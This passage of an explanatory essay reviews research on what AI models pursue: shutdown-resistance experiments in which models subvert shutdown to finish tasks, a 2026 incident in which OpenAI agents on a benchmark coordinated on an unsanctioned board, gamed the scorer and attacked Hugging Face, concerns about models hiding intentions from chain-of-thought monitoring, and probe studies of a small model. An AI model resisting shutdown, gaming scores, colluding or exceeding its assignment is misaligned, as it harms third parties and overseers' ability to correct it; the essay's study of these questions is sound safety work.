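METR's figures measure how often a model cheated but not what it was pursuing. Shutdown experiments give more evidence about that, because researchers changed the instructions and watched whether the behavior changed. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might be shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

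A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to decide which instruction comes first, so its resistance doesn't necessarily show that it wants to survive, as some people concluded. Palisade therefore tried firmer wording. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes prompts that first asked the model to allow the shutdown, then said that it must, then added that this took priority over any other instruction. Firmer wording reduced resistance but didn't end it, and according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent of trials.

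Other researchers repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, and the resistance disappeared. They argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that behavior so sensitive to wording is weak evidence of whether a model values its own survival. They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return if the test were modified or run more times.

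Palisade's data partly support them. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before the user's request. A model with a strong aim of staying switched on should resist equally wherever the instruction appears. But unclear wording can't easily explain why some models kept resisting after Palisade told them which instruction took priority.

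A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful but had given this less weight than an explicit order. Another replied that a model told to finish a task has a reason to avoid shutdown during that task, which is much narrower than a general tendency to preserve itself. An experiment could separate the two by removing the task-based reason to avoid shutdown, much as abolishing the profit tax would remove a firm's reason to avoid the tax. If researchers told the model that another copy would finish its work after the shutdown, a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to resist. Continued resistance would be better evidence of self-preservation, though not proof, since the model might not believe the researchers.

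### How far claims of scheming go beyond the evidence

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on scheming, by which they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of aims that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when, they argue, researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing for. They see the same risks in studies that present a striking transcript as a sign of a hidden goal. In the dispute over shutdown, a simple control of the kind they ask for changed the interpretation of a dramatic result.

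Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, and that waiting for a tidy experiment could mean waiting until the harm occurs. But one case does not show how common the behavior is or why it occurred, and Summerfield and colleagues find the evidence weak on those questions. Their paper also came out a year before an incident too large to dismiss as an anecdote.

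### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the nonprofit Redwood Research.

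Many of the first agents to look for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the required data without solving their tasks. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for ways to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that agents joined it mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

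In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that this was also the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and accounts. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment but wrote that it would help the group, and they seemed generally inclined to help their peers. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

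The agents' persistence is stronger evidence of a stable objective than a single shortcut on a test would be. They had a method that would have worked, thought they couldn't use it, and tried several others, including some that took days. Their aim seems to have been a passing score, since an agent that cared only about the benchmark's real purpose would have reported that its task was impossible. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face out of hostility or a wish for power, but their narrow aim still led to broad damage.

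Some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent was simply maximizing its own score. Many of these agents had little of their budget left or thought they could no longer pass, so they may have had little to lose. Not every agent joined in. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader points to one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

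The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They could not run experiments on the internal model responsible for most of the activity, so nobody has tested, for example, whether the agents that joined would still have done so if their own tasks had been solvable. The agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

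### Written reasons and internal signals

The evidence for the agents' motives comes largely from what they wrote, and written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model's behavior. Penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can change what a model writes more than what it does. METR therefore supports OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their chains of thought, which reduces the pressure on the models to conceal their intentions.

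METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A skeptic could object that this reasoning treats both frequent and rare visible misbehavior as bad signs. METR answers that outsiders can't use pre-release tests to tell whether a model behaves well or is just careful to avoid detection, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Economists face the same difficulty with a firm that shows no reaction to a tax.

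Researchers can also look inside a model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behavior and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that outsiders can inspect. They asked it to move through a grid with walls to a goal square, one step at a time, and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

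The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was following the goal and not memorized patterns. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games. If so, the detour was a habit, like a bookkeeping entry that a firm keeps making after the tax behind it has ended.

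They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal roughly where they were. The researchers could then test whether a wrong move came from a mistake about the grid or a failure to pursue the goal. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Economists face the same problem when a firm misses a tax refund because it doesn't know the rule, but they can't reconstruct what its managers believed in this way.

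The 58 percent figure calls for some caution because the model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one, with averages of 87 and 83 percent. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred picture to a single location each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several possible locations, the reconstruction did better than the real grid, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

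A more serious limit is that reading information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they tried did not alter the model's moves. Only changing every layer at once had an effect, and only at certain points in the text. They conclude that they have not yet shown that the internal map causes the behavior, even for a small model on a small grid with a goal they chose.
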